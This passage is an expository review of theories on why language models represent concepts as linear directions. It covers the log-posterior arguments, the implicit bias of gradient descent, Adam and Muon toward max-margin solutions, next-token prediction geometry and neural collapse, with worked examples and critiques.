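Liu and colleagues use ε to measure how nearly the text determines the concepts. It is 1 minus the probability of the most likely combination of concepts given both the context and the next token. They claim that the remainder vanishes when ε = 0. This holds only if the token alone determines the combination, so the exact case of the theorem again requires the assumption that every concept can be read off the token. In the "tie" example, 60 percent of the word's uses refer to clothing and 40 percent to a drawn match. If the context leaves no doubt that it means clothing, ε is zero, but h contains the term 0.4·log 0, which is minus infinity.

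For small but positive ε, Liu and colleagues add two conditions on the d + 1 tokens used to solve for f(x), which they call anchor tokens. First, swapping one anchor for another must barely change the probabilities of the concepts. The total variation distance between p(c|y) and p(c|y₀) (half the sum of the absolute differences) must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|. They justify this condition by noting that a token usually depends on only a few concepts, while each concept can produce many tokens.

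The second condition, coverage, limits the gap between log p(c|x, y) and log p(c|x, y₀) to a constant δ for every combination. Liu and colleagues describe it as mild, but the theorem also needs δ to approach zero. By Bayes' rule, the gap equals

log [ p(y|c) / p(y₀|c) ] − log [ p(y|x) / p(y₀|x) ]

The first term does not depend on the context, so if the gap is at most δ in every context, the log-odds of the two tokens can differ by at most 2δ between contexts. With δ = 0.1, the odds of one anchor token against another would never change by more than a factor of 1.22. With δ = 0, f(x) would be the same in every context, because the anchor tokens' log-odds determine it. Liu and colleagues' bound on the remainder in each log-odds also contains δ, so the permitted error is as large as the variation that the theorem is meant to explain.

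Their explanation of the condition mentions only combinations relevant to the context. With that restriction, the argument applies to any two contexts that share a relevant combination, but those that share none could still differ. Otherwise, the approximate linear form remains a hypothesis about trained models, though the equation with the remainder is sound.

### From log posteriors to concept directions

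If the remainder is negligible, the formula could explain all three senses of linearity at the last layer. Take two contexts that differ only in gender. Assume that gender is independent of the other concepts in each context, and that the probabilities of those other concepts are the same in both. Their contributions to the log posterior then cancel, which leaves

f(x₁) − f(x₀) = (change in the log-odds of gender)·u

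with the same vector u for all such pairs. For example, if one context makes "female" 99 percent certain and the other makes "male" 99 percent certain, the log-odds change by 9.2 and the embedding moves by 9.2u. A probe can recover the log-odds as long as u is not a combination of the other concepts' directions. Adding a multiple of u to the embedding has the same effect as changing the posterior of gender alone.

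Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by assuming instead that each context makes one combination nearly certain. This cannot replace the independence assumption, which is the same kind of assumption that the ratio condition needed. Near certainty makes the probabilities of all other combinations close to zero, and so the differences between them are too, but A acts on logarithms, which can differ greatly between tiny probabilities. If an unlikely combination has probability 0.001 in one context and 0.002 in the other, the logarithms differ by 0.69, and they still do when both probabilities are a thousand times smaller.

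### Simulations and tests on language models

Liu and colleagues first simulated hidden binary variables, masked one observed variable at a time, and trained a small network to predict it from the rest. With three hidden variables, a linear classifier recovered them more accurately from the network's features as the number of observed variables grew. This is consistent with the idea that the linear form improves when the text contains more information about the concepts. Linear classifiers could also recover four to eight hidden variables with randomly generated dependencies.

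For language models, they computed a difference vector and a linear probe for each of the 27 concepts of Park and colleagues, then measured the cosine between every difference vector and every probe. In models from the Pythia, LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1 families, the cosine was high when both belonged to the same concept and low otherwise. The same word pairs had supplied both vectors, so they repeated the test with half of the pairs for the differences and the other half for the probes, and the pattern remained. Probes trained on shuffled labels served as a chance baseline. Eight new contrasts, such as "authentic" against "fake", gave similar results.

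These experiments show that the concepts have reproducible directions, but they hardly test the theory. The theory requires only that a probe w satisfy w·u = 1, which barely constrains the angle between w and u. If u = (1, 0) and w = (1, 5), the condition holds and the cosine is 0.20. High dimension alone would also produce low cosines between different concepts. A more specific test would check whether f(x) moves in proportion to a concept's log-odds as the evidence in the context grows stronger. Word pairs cannot show this because they have only two values.

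Liu and colleagues also used the probes' accuracy on held-out pairs to measure the remainder indirectly. Accuracy was high for most concepts, which they took to mean that the remainder is small. But a probe can be accurate whenever a boundary separates the two classes, and many representations that are not linear in the log posterior allow that.

In their most direct check, Liu and colleagues tried to estimate ε and the total variation distances from the outputs of the 27 probes, scaled to add up to 1. The distances from a reference concept ranged from 0.075 to 0.294. Multiplying these by |log ε|, as in the bound on the remainder, gave at most 0.086, which they considered negligible. However, their estimate of ε was 0.7473, the 5 percent quantile, so the value was at least that high for about 95 percent of the inputs. The product is small because |log ε| is small when ε is close to 1, whereas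 the theorem is about ε close to 0. With ε = 0.01, the same distances would give products between 0.35 and 1.35.

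## 2024: how gradient descent can align concept differences

The log-odds theorem of Jiang and colleagues does not cover contexts such as "She is a", after which "king" has zero probability in their model. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so training can only approach it by pushing the scores of "king" and "queen" ever further apart. Many arrangements of the vectors would achieve this, and which one training produces depends on the algorithm's implicit bias, its tendency to pick one solution among the many that fit the data.

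### The max-margin direction

A linear classifier with weights w should give a positive score w·x to every point x in a dataset, where points in the negative class have their signs reversed. The exponential loss is the sum of exp(−w·x) over all points. The data are separable if some w classifies every point correctly. Doubling such a w lowers the loss, so no finite w is best, and gradient descent lengthens w forever. The classification depends only on the direction of w, and many directions usually separate the points.

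Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent with a small enough step size always ends up in the same direction. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ·log t + remainder

where ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵ·x ≥ 1 for every point. The remainder grows at most like log log t. The vector ŵ points in the max-margin direction, which leaves the largest gap between the classes.

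This happens because each point pulls w towards itself with a strength of exp(−w·x). If one point scores 20 and another scores 30, the first pulls e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as hard. The points with the lowest scores therefore come to determine the direction of w, which approaches that of a positive combination of those points alone. This is the defining property of the max-margin solution.

The starting point does not affect the limit, but convergence is very slow. The loss falls like 1/t, while the angle between w and ŵ typically falls only like 1/log t, so halving the angle requires squaring the number of steps.

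The theorem also holds for the logistic loss, and a version holds for softmax cross-entropy when each example has one correct class. Whether it holds depends on how fast the loss falls for well-classified points. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that the same limit holds for linear networks of any depth if the loss falls fast enough, but not if its tail is too heavy. Soudry and colleagues note that their own result covers the last layer of a deep network if that layer's inputs eventually stop changing and are separable.

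### The same problem for every pair

Jiang and colleagues found this classification problem inside next-token prediction. Let f₁ be the embedding of a context that fixes only that the next word is female, such as "She is a", and f₀ the embedding of its male counterpart, "He is a". For the pair "king" and "queen", let Δ = g(queen) − g(king). By the softmax identity, the odds of "king" against "queen" after "She is a" are exp(−Δ·f₁), and the odds of "queen" against "king" after "He is a" are exp(Δ·f₀). Both should be zero, so Jiang and colleagues minimize their sum,

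exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀)

added up over all pairs. This is the exponential loss again, with Δ as the weights and f₁ and −f₀ as the two data points. The difference vector for "man" and "woman" has the same loss with the same two points. If the context embeddings stay fixed, gradient descent therefore turns every gender difference towards the same max-margin direction, and the cosine between any two of them approaches 1. The frequencies of the words play no part.

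For example, let f₁ = (2, 0) and f₀ = (0, 1). The shortest Δ with Δ·f₁ ≥ 1 and −Δ·f₀ ≥ 1 is (0.5, −1), so every gender difference ends up proportional to (0.5, −1). The context difference f₁ − f₀ is (2, −1), which is 37 degrees away from that direction (cosine 0.8). The two directions would coincide only if f₁ and f₀ had equal lengths.

The theorem requires only that f₁ and f₀ differ, which is slightly too weak, because they must point in different directions. If they were (1, 0) and (2, 0), no Δ could have a positive inner product with one and a negative inner product with the other.

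The slow convergence to ŵ is less of a problem because differences can align with each other before they get close to ŵ. With very small steps, the example has an exact solution, in which a difference that starts at zero is (½ log(1 + 4t), −log(1 + t)) after training time t. Two differences that start at right angles, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), are only 0.4 degrees apart at t = 10, although both are still 12 degrees from the max-margin direction.

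In more than two dimensions, however, Δ can also have a part perpendicular to both f₁ and f₀, which never changes because every update is a combination of the two. Training can only make the rest of Δ longer relative to this part. If two differences start with unrelated perpendicular parts of length r, their cosine reaches 0.9 when the part they share is 3r long. With the contexts above, this happens at about t = 10 if r is 1 but at about t = 500,000 if r is 5, so the alignment is quick only if the vectors start out short.

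By the same argument, differences can become nearly parallel even when the log-odds don't match. In the earlier case where royal words are more often male than other words, the log-odds after "I am a" were 1.39 for "king" and "queen" but 0 for "man" and "woman". This mismatch is finite, while training on contexts that fix gender keeps lengthening the part that the two difference vectors share. If f("I am a") has length 1 and is perpendicular to the shared direction, the mismatch adds a component of length 1.39 to one of the vectors. The cosine between them is then 0.82 when the shared part has length 2, and 0.99 when it has length 10. Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that learning the zero probabilities dominates the direction of the differences.

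### Training both sides at once

In real training, the context embeddings change too. Jiang and colleagues first consider a single context vector u and word difference v with the loss L = exp(−u·v). Each gradient descent step of size η adds ηL·v to u and ηL·u to v, which multiplies the sum u + v by 1 + ηL and the difference u − v by 1 − ηL. The sum keeps its direction and grows without bound while the difference shrinks, so both vectors turn towards the sum and their cosine similarity approaches 1.

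How far u and v turn toward each other before the predictions are good depends on their initial lengths. Suppose they start perpendicular, each with length 1, and the steps are very small. When the odds of the wrong word have fallen to 1.2 percent, the cosine of the angle between u and v is 0.98. If both start with length 3, the cosine is only 0.44 at the same odds, because longer vectors need less alignment to produce a large inner product.

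For the full subproblem, with two contexts and any number of pairs, Jiang and colleagues assume that f₁, f₀ and all the word differences start perpendicular to one another and equally long. By symmetry, every pair then has the same loss ℓ at every step. Each step adds ηℓ·(f₁ − f₀) to every word difference, and adds 2ηℓ times the sum of the word differences to the context difference f₁ − f₀. These updates turn the word differences and the context difference towards each other, and in the limit they are all parallel.

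This is a stronger result than parallel differences alone. Adding f₁ − f₀ to the context embedding would then shift the prediction for every pair towards its female word, so a direction computed from contexts would work on words. The result also explains why ordinary angles can be informative even though the loss does not determine them. A change of coordinates that leaves all predictions unchanged still changes the path of gradient descent, so training can favour some coordinates over others.

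The assumption about the starting vectors is strong, because making K pairs and two contexts mutually perpendicular requires at least K + 2 dimensions. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space approximately satisfy it, and Jiang and colleagues suspect from their simulations that the assumption is unnecessary.

### Perpendicular directions for different concepts

Contexts that fix other concepts also shape the gender direction. If every context that fixed gender also fixed royalty, training could give royal words one gender direction and non-royal words a different one. Contexts like "She is a", which fix only gender, align the two directions.

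Jiang and colleagues also derive when the directions of two concepts are perpendicular. In the example with independent concepts, the log-odds of "king" to "queen" are 1.39 after both "I am a" and "The ruler of a kingdom is a". If the model matches these log-odds, the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" has the same inner product with both context embeddings. This word difference is therefore perpendicular to the difference between the context embeddings, which represents the change in context that specifies royalty. If each concept's word and context directions also coincide, as joint training promotes, the word differences for gender are perpendicular to those for royalty.

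They state this theorem for concepts that are separate in the dependency graph, but the proof doesn't need that restriction. In their model, learning that the next word is royal rules out "man" and "woman" and scales up the probabilities of "king" and "queen" by the same factor, so the ratio between those two probabilities stays the same even if gender and royalty are strongly dependent. Dependence matters only for the further assumption that the king–queen and man–woman differences are parallel.

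This may explain why, in simulations by Jiang and colleagues, different concepts had nearly perpendicular directions whether or not the graph connected them. Their own explanation is that difference vectors grow long, so a modest inner product between two of them gives a small cosine.

### Simulations

To test whether the full prediction task behaves like the subproblem, Jiang and colleagues generated random dependency graphs with three to seven binary concepts. They drew each conditional probability at random between 0.3 and 0.7, sampled combinations of concept values, and hid some of the values. The model had to predict the full combination from the remaining values. Its vectors had as many dimensions as there were concepts.

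The table gives the average cosines between difference vectors of the same concept.

| Training | Concepts | Word differences with each other | Context differences with each other | Word with context differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 6 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
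| Adam | 3 | 0.910 | 0.923 | 0.926 |
| Adam | 7 | 0.966 | 0.918 | 0.929 |
| At most 100 patterns of hidden values | 10 | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.934 |
| Contexts and tokens missing | 10 | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| Contexts and tokens missing | 12 | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

With three concepts there are four pairs and two contexts but only three dimensions, so the vectors could not all have started perpendicular to one another. The cosines were still high, so the alignment does not depend on a perpendicular start. Using fewer dimensions than concepts lowered the cosines only slightly.

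Results are weakest in the setting most like real language, where many combinations of concepts have no token. With 12 concepts, the average cosine between context differences fell to 0.551. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these larger models may have needed more training, or that the additional zero probabilities disturb the alignment.

The simulated concepts also depended only weakly on one another. Their conditional probabilities were between 0.3 and 0.7, so a concept's log-odds given its parents in the graph always lay between −0.85 and 0.85. The simulations show that concepts don't have to be exactly independent, but they don't test dependencies as strong as those in real text.

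### Tests on LLaMA-2

The theory predicts that context differences should point in the same direction as word differences for the same concept. To test this in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues used passages from books in four language pairs: French–Spanish, French–German, English–French and German–Spanish. For each pair, they averaged the differences between the embeddings of each passage and its translation, then compared this average with the average word difference for each of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues had used. The cosine similarity was relatively high for the matching language pair, nearly as high for related language pairs, and low for unrelated concepts.

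A second test used Winograd sentences, which come in pairs that differ in a word or two, such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and the same sentence with "heavy" in place of "weak". Jiang and colleagues compared the context difference of each pair with the difference between the contrasting words. The average cosine was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for mismatched ones, with maxima of 0.161 and 0.081. They also compared the context differences with the 27 concepts. The highest cosine was 0.311, between male–female and a pair of sentences ending in "charming woman" and "charming baby". The next highest was 0.309, between small–big and a pair contrasting "wide" with "narrow".

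Jiang and colleagues consider this partial alignment strong support for the theory, and attribute the low values to the complexity of language and to concepts that need more than one dimension. But some alignment follows from good prediction alone. The softmax identity implies that the inner product of a context difference and a word difference equals the change in the log-odds of the two words from one context to the other. If a French passage makes French words more likely than its Spanish translation does, the inner product must be positive, whatever algorithm trained the model. The theory about gradient descent also predicts a cosine close to 1, but a cosine of 0.042 is an angle of almost 88 degrees. The tests therefore support the link between contexts and words, but not the proposed mechanism.

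### Other optimizers

Developers usually train large language models with variants of Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each coordinate's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Each coordinate then moves at roughly the same speed, even if its gradient is tiny. In a two-dimensional test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam had not reached the max-margin direction after 2 million passes through the data.

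Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam maximizes a margin that measures the size of w by its largest absolute coordinate instead of its Euclidean length. This determines the direction of w only if the best solution is unique. With f₁ = (2, 0) and f₀ = (0, 1), every vector (a, −1) with a between 0.5 and 1 has the maximum margin, so the theorem would allow gender differences up to 18 degrees apart. The tie comes from the zero in f₀. If f₀ is (0.1, 1), the only solution is (0.476, −1), and the gender differences of all pairs must point in that direction.

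Zhang and colleagues left out the stability constant ε, a small number, often 10⁻⁸, that practical versions of Adam add to the denominator. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent. Earlier work had proved that it then eventually reaches the ordinary max-margin direction. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes. For most of the decreasing step-size schedules they studied, the updates come to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps that grows like a power of log(1/ε), but the classifier itself takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε to turn. In their experiments with ε = 10⁻¹¹, about 83 percent of the gap between the two solutions remained after the updates had come to resemble gradient descent. Training runs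 of ordinary length may therefore stay closer to the solution Zhang and colleagues describe.

Both results assume that every step uses the whole dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam with one example per step can reach the ordinary max-margin direction on some datasets. On others, it maximizes the margin under a norm that depends on the data. Since all pairs have the same two data points, they would presumably share that norm.

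Gradient descent and Adam update each pair separately, but Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, takes the gradient of a whole matrix and makes that gradient's singular values roughly equal. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) established that an idealized form of Muon maximizes a spectral margin, which measures the matrix by its largest singular value. This margin alone does not favour parallel differences. If we add a third coordinate of zero to both contexts, the differences (0.5, −1, 1.118) and (0.5, −1, −1.118) are perpendicular, yet they have the same spectral margin as two copies of (0.5, −1, 0). However, Muon's updates never use the third coordinate, so training from short vectors would not produce the perpendicular pair.

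Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that Muon as used in practice has the same limit as gradient descent. This version only approximates the idealized step and adds a stability constant, and its update becomes proportional to the gradient when gradients are very small. The word differences then share the ordinary max-margin direction again.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, changes the problem more fundamentally because it stops the vectors from growing forever. Soudry and colleagues note that the best solution under a fixed penalty on length is generally not the max-margin one. The penalty still helps with alignment. With a penalty on the squared length of Δ, the loss has a single minimum, which is the same for all pairs, and the random starting parts decay to zero, whereas without the penalty they only become small relative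 to the growing vectors. For AdamW, the usual combination of Adam with weight decay, Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that if training converges, it solves the original problem with a limit on the size of every coordinate.

The table shows where these results lead with f₁ = (2, 0) and f₀ = (0, 1).

| Training | Direction of the word differences | Cosine with the context difference |
|---|---|---|
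| Gradient descent | (0.5, −1) | 0.80 |
| Adam without ε | (a, −1), with a from 0.5 to 1 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Adam with ε, eventually | (0.5, −1) | 0.80 |
| Practical Muon, eventually | (0.5, −1) | 0.80 |
| Gradient descent with a penalty of 0.01·\|Δ\|² | (1.97, −2.86) | 0.88 |
| AdamW, if it converges | (1, −1) | 0.95 |

The common direction changes with the optimizer, but except for ties, the word differences still align with one another. They align mainly because every pair has the same two data points.

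These theorems all keep the contexts fixed. For joint training, the proof by Jiang and colleagues covers only gradient descent, though their simulations with Adam also gave cosines above 0.9 between word and context differences. A simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate may explain this. With the loss exp(−u·v), each coordinate of u moves in the direction given by the sign of the matching coordinate of v, and vice versa. If the two signs differ, both coordinates shrink until the smaller one crosses zero and takes the other's sign. Both then grow at the same speed, so, barring exact ties, u and v still align.

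### Contexts without exact zeros

The theorem's two contexts give one word of every pair a probability of exactly zero, but few real contexts do. For example, "She is a" can precede "king" in an article about chess or drag, and many people call a woman an actor. When both words of a pair have positive probability, the best log-odds are finite, so Δ stops growing and the data determine its inner products with f₁ and f₀.

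Suppose that "queen" is 1,000 times as likely as "king" after "She is a", and "king" is 1,000 times as likely as "queen" after "He is a". With the same two context vectors as before, the best difference is (3.45, −6.91). If "actress" is only twice as likely as "actor" after "She is a", but "actor" is still 1,000 times as likely as "actress" after "He is a", the best difference for that pair is (0.35, −6.91). The angle between the two differences is 24 degrees (a cosine of 0.92). Further training would not reduce this angle, because it reflects a real difference in how people use the words.

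The vectors also have less time to grow than the theorem assumes. Large language models are trained on most of their text only once, and their loss stays well above zero. In contrast, Soudry and colleagues illustrated slow convergence with an image classifier that went through its data 4,000 times and reached a training loss of 0.00003. The implicit bias can still affect pairs with very lopsided odds, whose difference vectors keep growing for a long time, but for other pairs the log-odds matter more.

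The sum of odds that Jiang and colleagues minimize is also only part of the cross-entropy loss. It compares the two words of each pair but doesn't compare "queen" with "woman", although both can follow "She is a". A fuller theory has to cover contexts where several next words are possible and many others never occur.

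## 2024–2026: what training extracts from the words a context allows

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analysed the full cross-entropy loss, including contexts that several words can follow. For example, after "She is excellent at her role as a", the training text may continue with "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother", each with its own frequency, but never with "run". A context allows the tokens that follow it somewhere in the training text and disallows all others.

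### A finite part and a growing part

Thrampoulidis keeps the context embeddings f(x) fixed and trains only the unembeddings g(y), by gradient descent. To bring the loss down to its lowest possible value, the model has to match the frequencies of the allowed tokens and give the disallowed ones a probability of zero. Matching the frequencies takes a finite vector g*(y) for each token, with

f(x)·(g*(y) − g*(y′)) = log [ p(y|x) / p(y′|x) ] whenever x allows both y and y′

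To approach the zeros, the model keeps growing along a further set of vectors ĝ(y). These must leave the odds between allowed tokens unchanged and put every allowed token ahead of every disallowed one:

f(x)·(ĝ(y) − ĝ(y′)) = 0 if x allows both tokens, and at least 1 if x allows y but not y′

Thrampoulidis proved that if both sets of conditions have solutions, gradient descent approaches the smallest solution of each, measured by total squared length. Late in training,

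g(y) ≈ g*(y) + t·ĝ(y)

where t grows without limit. The vectors ĝ(y) are the max-margin solution of the previous section, with the margin now between allowed and disallowed tokens. Solutions certainly exist if the context embeddings are linearly independent, but that requires at least as many dimensions as distinct contexts, and no real language model has so many.

Matching log-odds and implicit bias are thus two parts of one solution, although Jiang and colleagues treated them in separate arguments. The context embeddings determine whether either part makes concept differences parallel. For example, suppose the tokens are "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", and four contexts allow only royals, only commoners, only males and only females. If the context embeddings are perpendicular and of length 1, they can serve as coordinate axes. Each token then has coordinate ½ for the two contexts that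 allow it and −½ for the other two, so the rows of this table are the vectors ĝ(y).

| Token | Royals only | Commoners only | Males only | Females only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| queen | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| man | −½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| woman | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |

The growing part is (0, 0, 1, −1) for both king minus queen and man minus woman. Suppose that royals and commoners are equally common and that 80 percent of each group is male. The log-odds are then 1.39 for both pairs, but the finite part of king minus queen is (1.39, 0, 0, 0), while that of man minus woman is (0, 1.39, 0, 0). The data contain no information about "king" against "queen" after a context that allows only commoners, so gradient descent leaves that difference at zero. The cosine between the full differences is therefore 0.51 at t = 1, 0.90 at t = 3 and 0.96 at t = 5.

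If the contexts for royals and commoners had similar embeddings, matching log-odds would also align the finite parts. A theory that holds the context embeddings fixed cannot predict whether they are similar.

### The matrix of allowed words

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction by also treating the context embeddings as free parameters, with one vector per context. To stand in for long training, the analysis adds a small penalty on the embeddings' squared length and lets the penalty shrink to zero. The finite part then becomes negligible relative to the growing part, so the limiting directions depend only on which tokens can follow each context, not on how often they do. Contexts with the same set of allowed tokens collapse to one direction, as Zhao (2025) put it in *The implicit geometry of language*.

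Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, ask what these directions mean. They build a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each context, enter 1 if the token can follow the context and 0 otherwise, and subtract each column's average. A singular value decomposition writes this centred matrix as a sum of patterns. Each pattern has a score for every token, a score for every context and a strength, the singular value σ. The limiting vectors are these scores, each multiplied by √σ, up to a rotation and an overall scale, provided the scores are taken from the max-margin solution. The centred matrix is a proxy for that solution. Theory supports the proxy only in symmetric cases, but experiments support it more widely.

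For the four contexts above, the proxy is exact, and the centred matrix is the table itself. It has two patterns, both with a singular value of √2. One assigns ½ to the royals and −½ to the commoners, and the other assigns ½ to the males and −½ to the females. With rank as the first coordinate and gender as the second, "king" is at (0.59, 0.59), "queen" at (0.59, −0.59), "man" at (−0.59, 0.59) and "woman" at (−0.59, −0.59). The context for males is at (0, 0.84) and the one for females at (0, −0.84). The difference between "king" and "queen" equals the difference between "man" and "woman", and both point in the same direction as the difference between the male and female contexts. Gender is also perpendicular to rank. Jiang and colleagues reached the same arrangement by assuming perpendicular starting vectors, but that assumption is unnecessary here.

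The matrix also determines the odds of "man" against "woman" after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", which Jiang and colleagues had to assume. The context disallows both words, so they get the same score. A coarser version of the ratio condition remains: a context should allow "king" but not "queen" only if it also allows "man" but not "woman", and likewise with the genders reversed. Texts about bees still violate this condition because they allow "queen" but not "king" without making the same distinction between "woman" and "man".

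Replacing frequencies with a yes or no makes the limit exaggerate the difference between a word that occurs once in a context and one that never occurs. Suppose a single text has "queen" after the context for males. With fixed perpendicular contexts, the growing parts of the two gender differences become (0, 0, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 1, −1), which are 45 degrees apart. In practice, the angle between the full differences would take a long time to get near 45 degrees. If "king" is 1,000 times as common as "queen" in that context, the finite part still keeps the two words 6.9 apart there, and the growing part would first have to become much longer than that.

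### Strong patterns come first

If each of the two rank contexts occurs in two different wordings, the matrix has six columns. The singular value for rank rises from √2 to 2, and the one for gender stays at √2, so the model learns rank first.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis derive this order for a version of the problem with squared error in place of cross-entropy, using a known exact solution for two-layer linear networks. If the vectors start out small and already lined up with the patterns, the strength s of each pattern in the model's scores follows

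ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

While s is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to σ. If both patterns start at s = 0.0001, rank reaches half its final strength at t = 2.5 and gender at t = 3.4. For very small starting values, the time to reach half strength is proportional to 1/σ. No such formula exists for cross-entropy, where the strengths never stop growing, but in simulations the stronger patterns again grew first.

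Zhao and Thrampoulidis also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". By the 20th pass through the data, it had learned which attributes are followed by an animal and which by a plant. It learned narrower categories, such as things that live in water, between the 40th and the 200th pass.

A pattern can be strong because it appears often in the data. One test used images of four different digits, with 100 images each for two of the digits and 10 each for the other two. In theory, the relative strength is 3.2 for the distinction between the two common digits, 2.3 for the one between common and rare digits, and 1 for the one between the two rare digits. The network learned the distinctions in that order. Giving the rare digits more weight in the loss makes all the strengths equal, and the squared-error theory then predicts that the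 network learns every distinction at the same time.

### Sign patterns in real text

Zhao and Thrampoulidis also studied real text, taking 1,000 tokens and 10,000 frequent contexts of two to six tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They did the same with WikiText-2, a sample of Wikipedia. Single patterns mostly had no recognizable meaning, but combinations of their signs more often did. In TinyStories, words that score positive on both of the two strongest patterns are largely verbs, the sign of the third pattern separates past from present tense, and the fifth picks out forms ending in "-ing". Using the five to seven strongest patterns, they also found groups of proper names, prepositions, months, numbers and units.

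The four-word example shows one reason single patterns can be hard to interpret. When rank and gender have equal singular values, the decomposition is not unique. In an equally valid pair of patterns, one contrasts "king" with "woman" and the other contrasts "queen" with "man", and neither is a natural concept. The word vectors are the same apart from a rotation, so the gender differences stay parallel. A concept can therefore have a clear direction that is not one of the singular directions.

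A sign pattern is a weaker structure than a concept direction. Each sign divides the space in two, and a group such as past-tense verbs is the region where several of these halves overlap. Finding such regions does not show that the difference between "walk" and "walked" is parallel to the difference between "see" and "saw".

The evidence also consists mainly of word clouds, each showing the 40 most typical words of a group. Seven patterns give 128 combinations of signs. Zhao and Thrampoulidis report that only some are coherent, but they give no score or chance baseline for how many. They also looked for sign patterns in GPT-2, where they found more groups related to meaning. But the full matrix for GPT-2's training text was impractical to compute, so they decomposed the model's output vectors instead. This shows that the main directions of those vectors carry linguistic information, but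 not that the directions come from the matrix of allowed words.

The theory assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, but LLaMA-2 has only about an eighth as many dimensions as tokens. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggest that a model with fewer dimensions keeps the strongest patterns and drops the rest. In a small synthetic test with three dimensions and squared error, the model kept the three strongest patterns.

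### When every context is unique

All this structure comes from contexts that share allowed tokens. But a passage of several hundred words almost never occurs twice in a training set, so its column in the matrix has a single 1, for the token that came next. If all tokens are also equally common, every pattern has the same strength, and the matrix contains no information about meaning.

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern in image classifiers, called neural collapse, that gives a definite prediction for this case. When a classifier trains until its loss is almost zero, the last-layer vectors of all examples in a class shrink to one point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart. The point for trucks is then as far from the point for cars as from the point for dogs. With four classes, the points are the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

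If the classes are the next tokens "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", collapse places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The difference between "king" and "queen" and the difference between "man" and "woman" are then opposite edges, which are perpendicular rather than parallel. A linear probe for gender would still work, since a plane can separate any two corners from the other two. But a probe for the arbitrary grouping of "king" and "woman" against "queen" and "man" would work equally well, so a probe's success would no longer be evidence of a concept.

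Researchers have disagreed about how much it matters when every context has only one next token. Thrampoulidis (2024) called such a training set "essentially improbable" in practice, and in 2025 he and Zhao argued that the short contexts at the start of each text supply plenty of shared tokens. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) starts from the opposite premise, that unique contexts dominate modern training. Both descriptions can be right, since every long text begins with a few short contexts that other texts share.

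### Structure that appears before collapse

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on three artificial languages in which every context was unique and had exactly one next token. In the simplest language, each context consists of an identification number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle", and the correct answer is one of eight labels such as "red circle". There are 800 contexts, 100 for each label. Under the loss, "red circle" is no more similar to "red square" than to "blue star".

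After each pass through the data, the inner products between the last-layer vectors of all 800 contexts were compared with two ideal tables. One table counts the attributes that two contexts share (0, 1 or 2), and the other records only whether they have the same label. The correlation with shared attributes peaked early and came close to 1 for some models. By the 10,000th pass it had fallen, while the correlation with the labels had kept rising. The largest models showed both phases most clearly, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain the early structure.

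If the correlation with the table of shared attributes is 1, each vector behaves like the sum of a colour part and a shape part, plus a component that all the vectors share. Corresponding differences are then parallel, so the step from red to blue is the same for circles as for squares. The early phase therefore has linear concepts in the first sense, and full collapse removes them.

Contexts with the same label also share both attributes, so even a fully collapsed model would have a correlation of 0.71 with the table of shared attributes in this language. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels, and the correlations still rose early and declined later.

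The other two languages had more complicated rules but gave similar results. In one, the class of the subject and the class of the verb together determine which of 100 kinds of object comes next, just as "the cat devoured the" makes "tuna" more likely than "cookie". The verb classes had very unequal frequencies, and some structure beyond the labels remained at the end of training. In the other, brackets mark a tree, and the category of the last token depends on a token that is close to it in the tree but not necessarily in the string. The semantic structure took longer to peak in this language, and traces of it remained after the 10,000th pass, especially in models with only 8 or 16 dimensions.

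The explanation is that parts of the input recur, even though each whole context is unique. Across many contexts, "dark red" is followed by all four labels for red things, and so is "light red". Single tokens therefore still have the statistics that word-vector theories rely on. Those statistics disappear only in a theory that gives every context its own free vector, which a transformer does not do.

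To study this mechanism, Zhao and colleagues used a much simpler model, which adds up a vector for each feature of the context and rescales the sum to length 1. When this model learns from one red circle, it changes the vector for "red", which moves every other red context as well. They proved that if the model starts out with nearly equal probabilities for all labels, the first step of gradient descent changes the contexts in proportion to

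I + m·BᵀB

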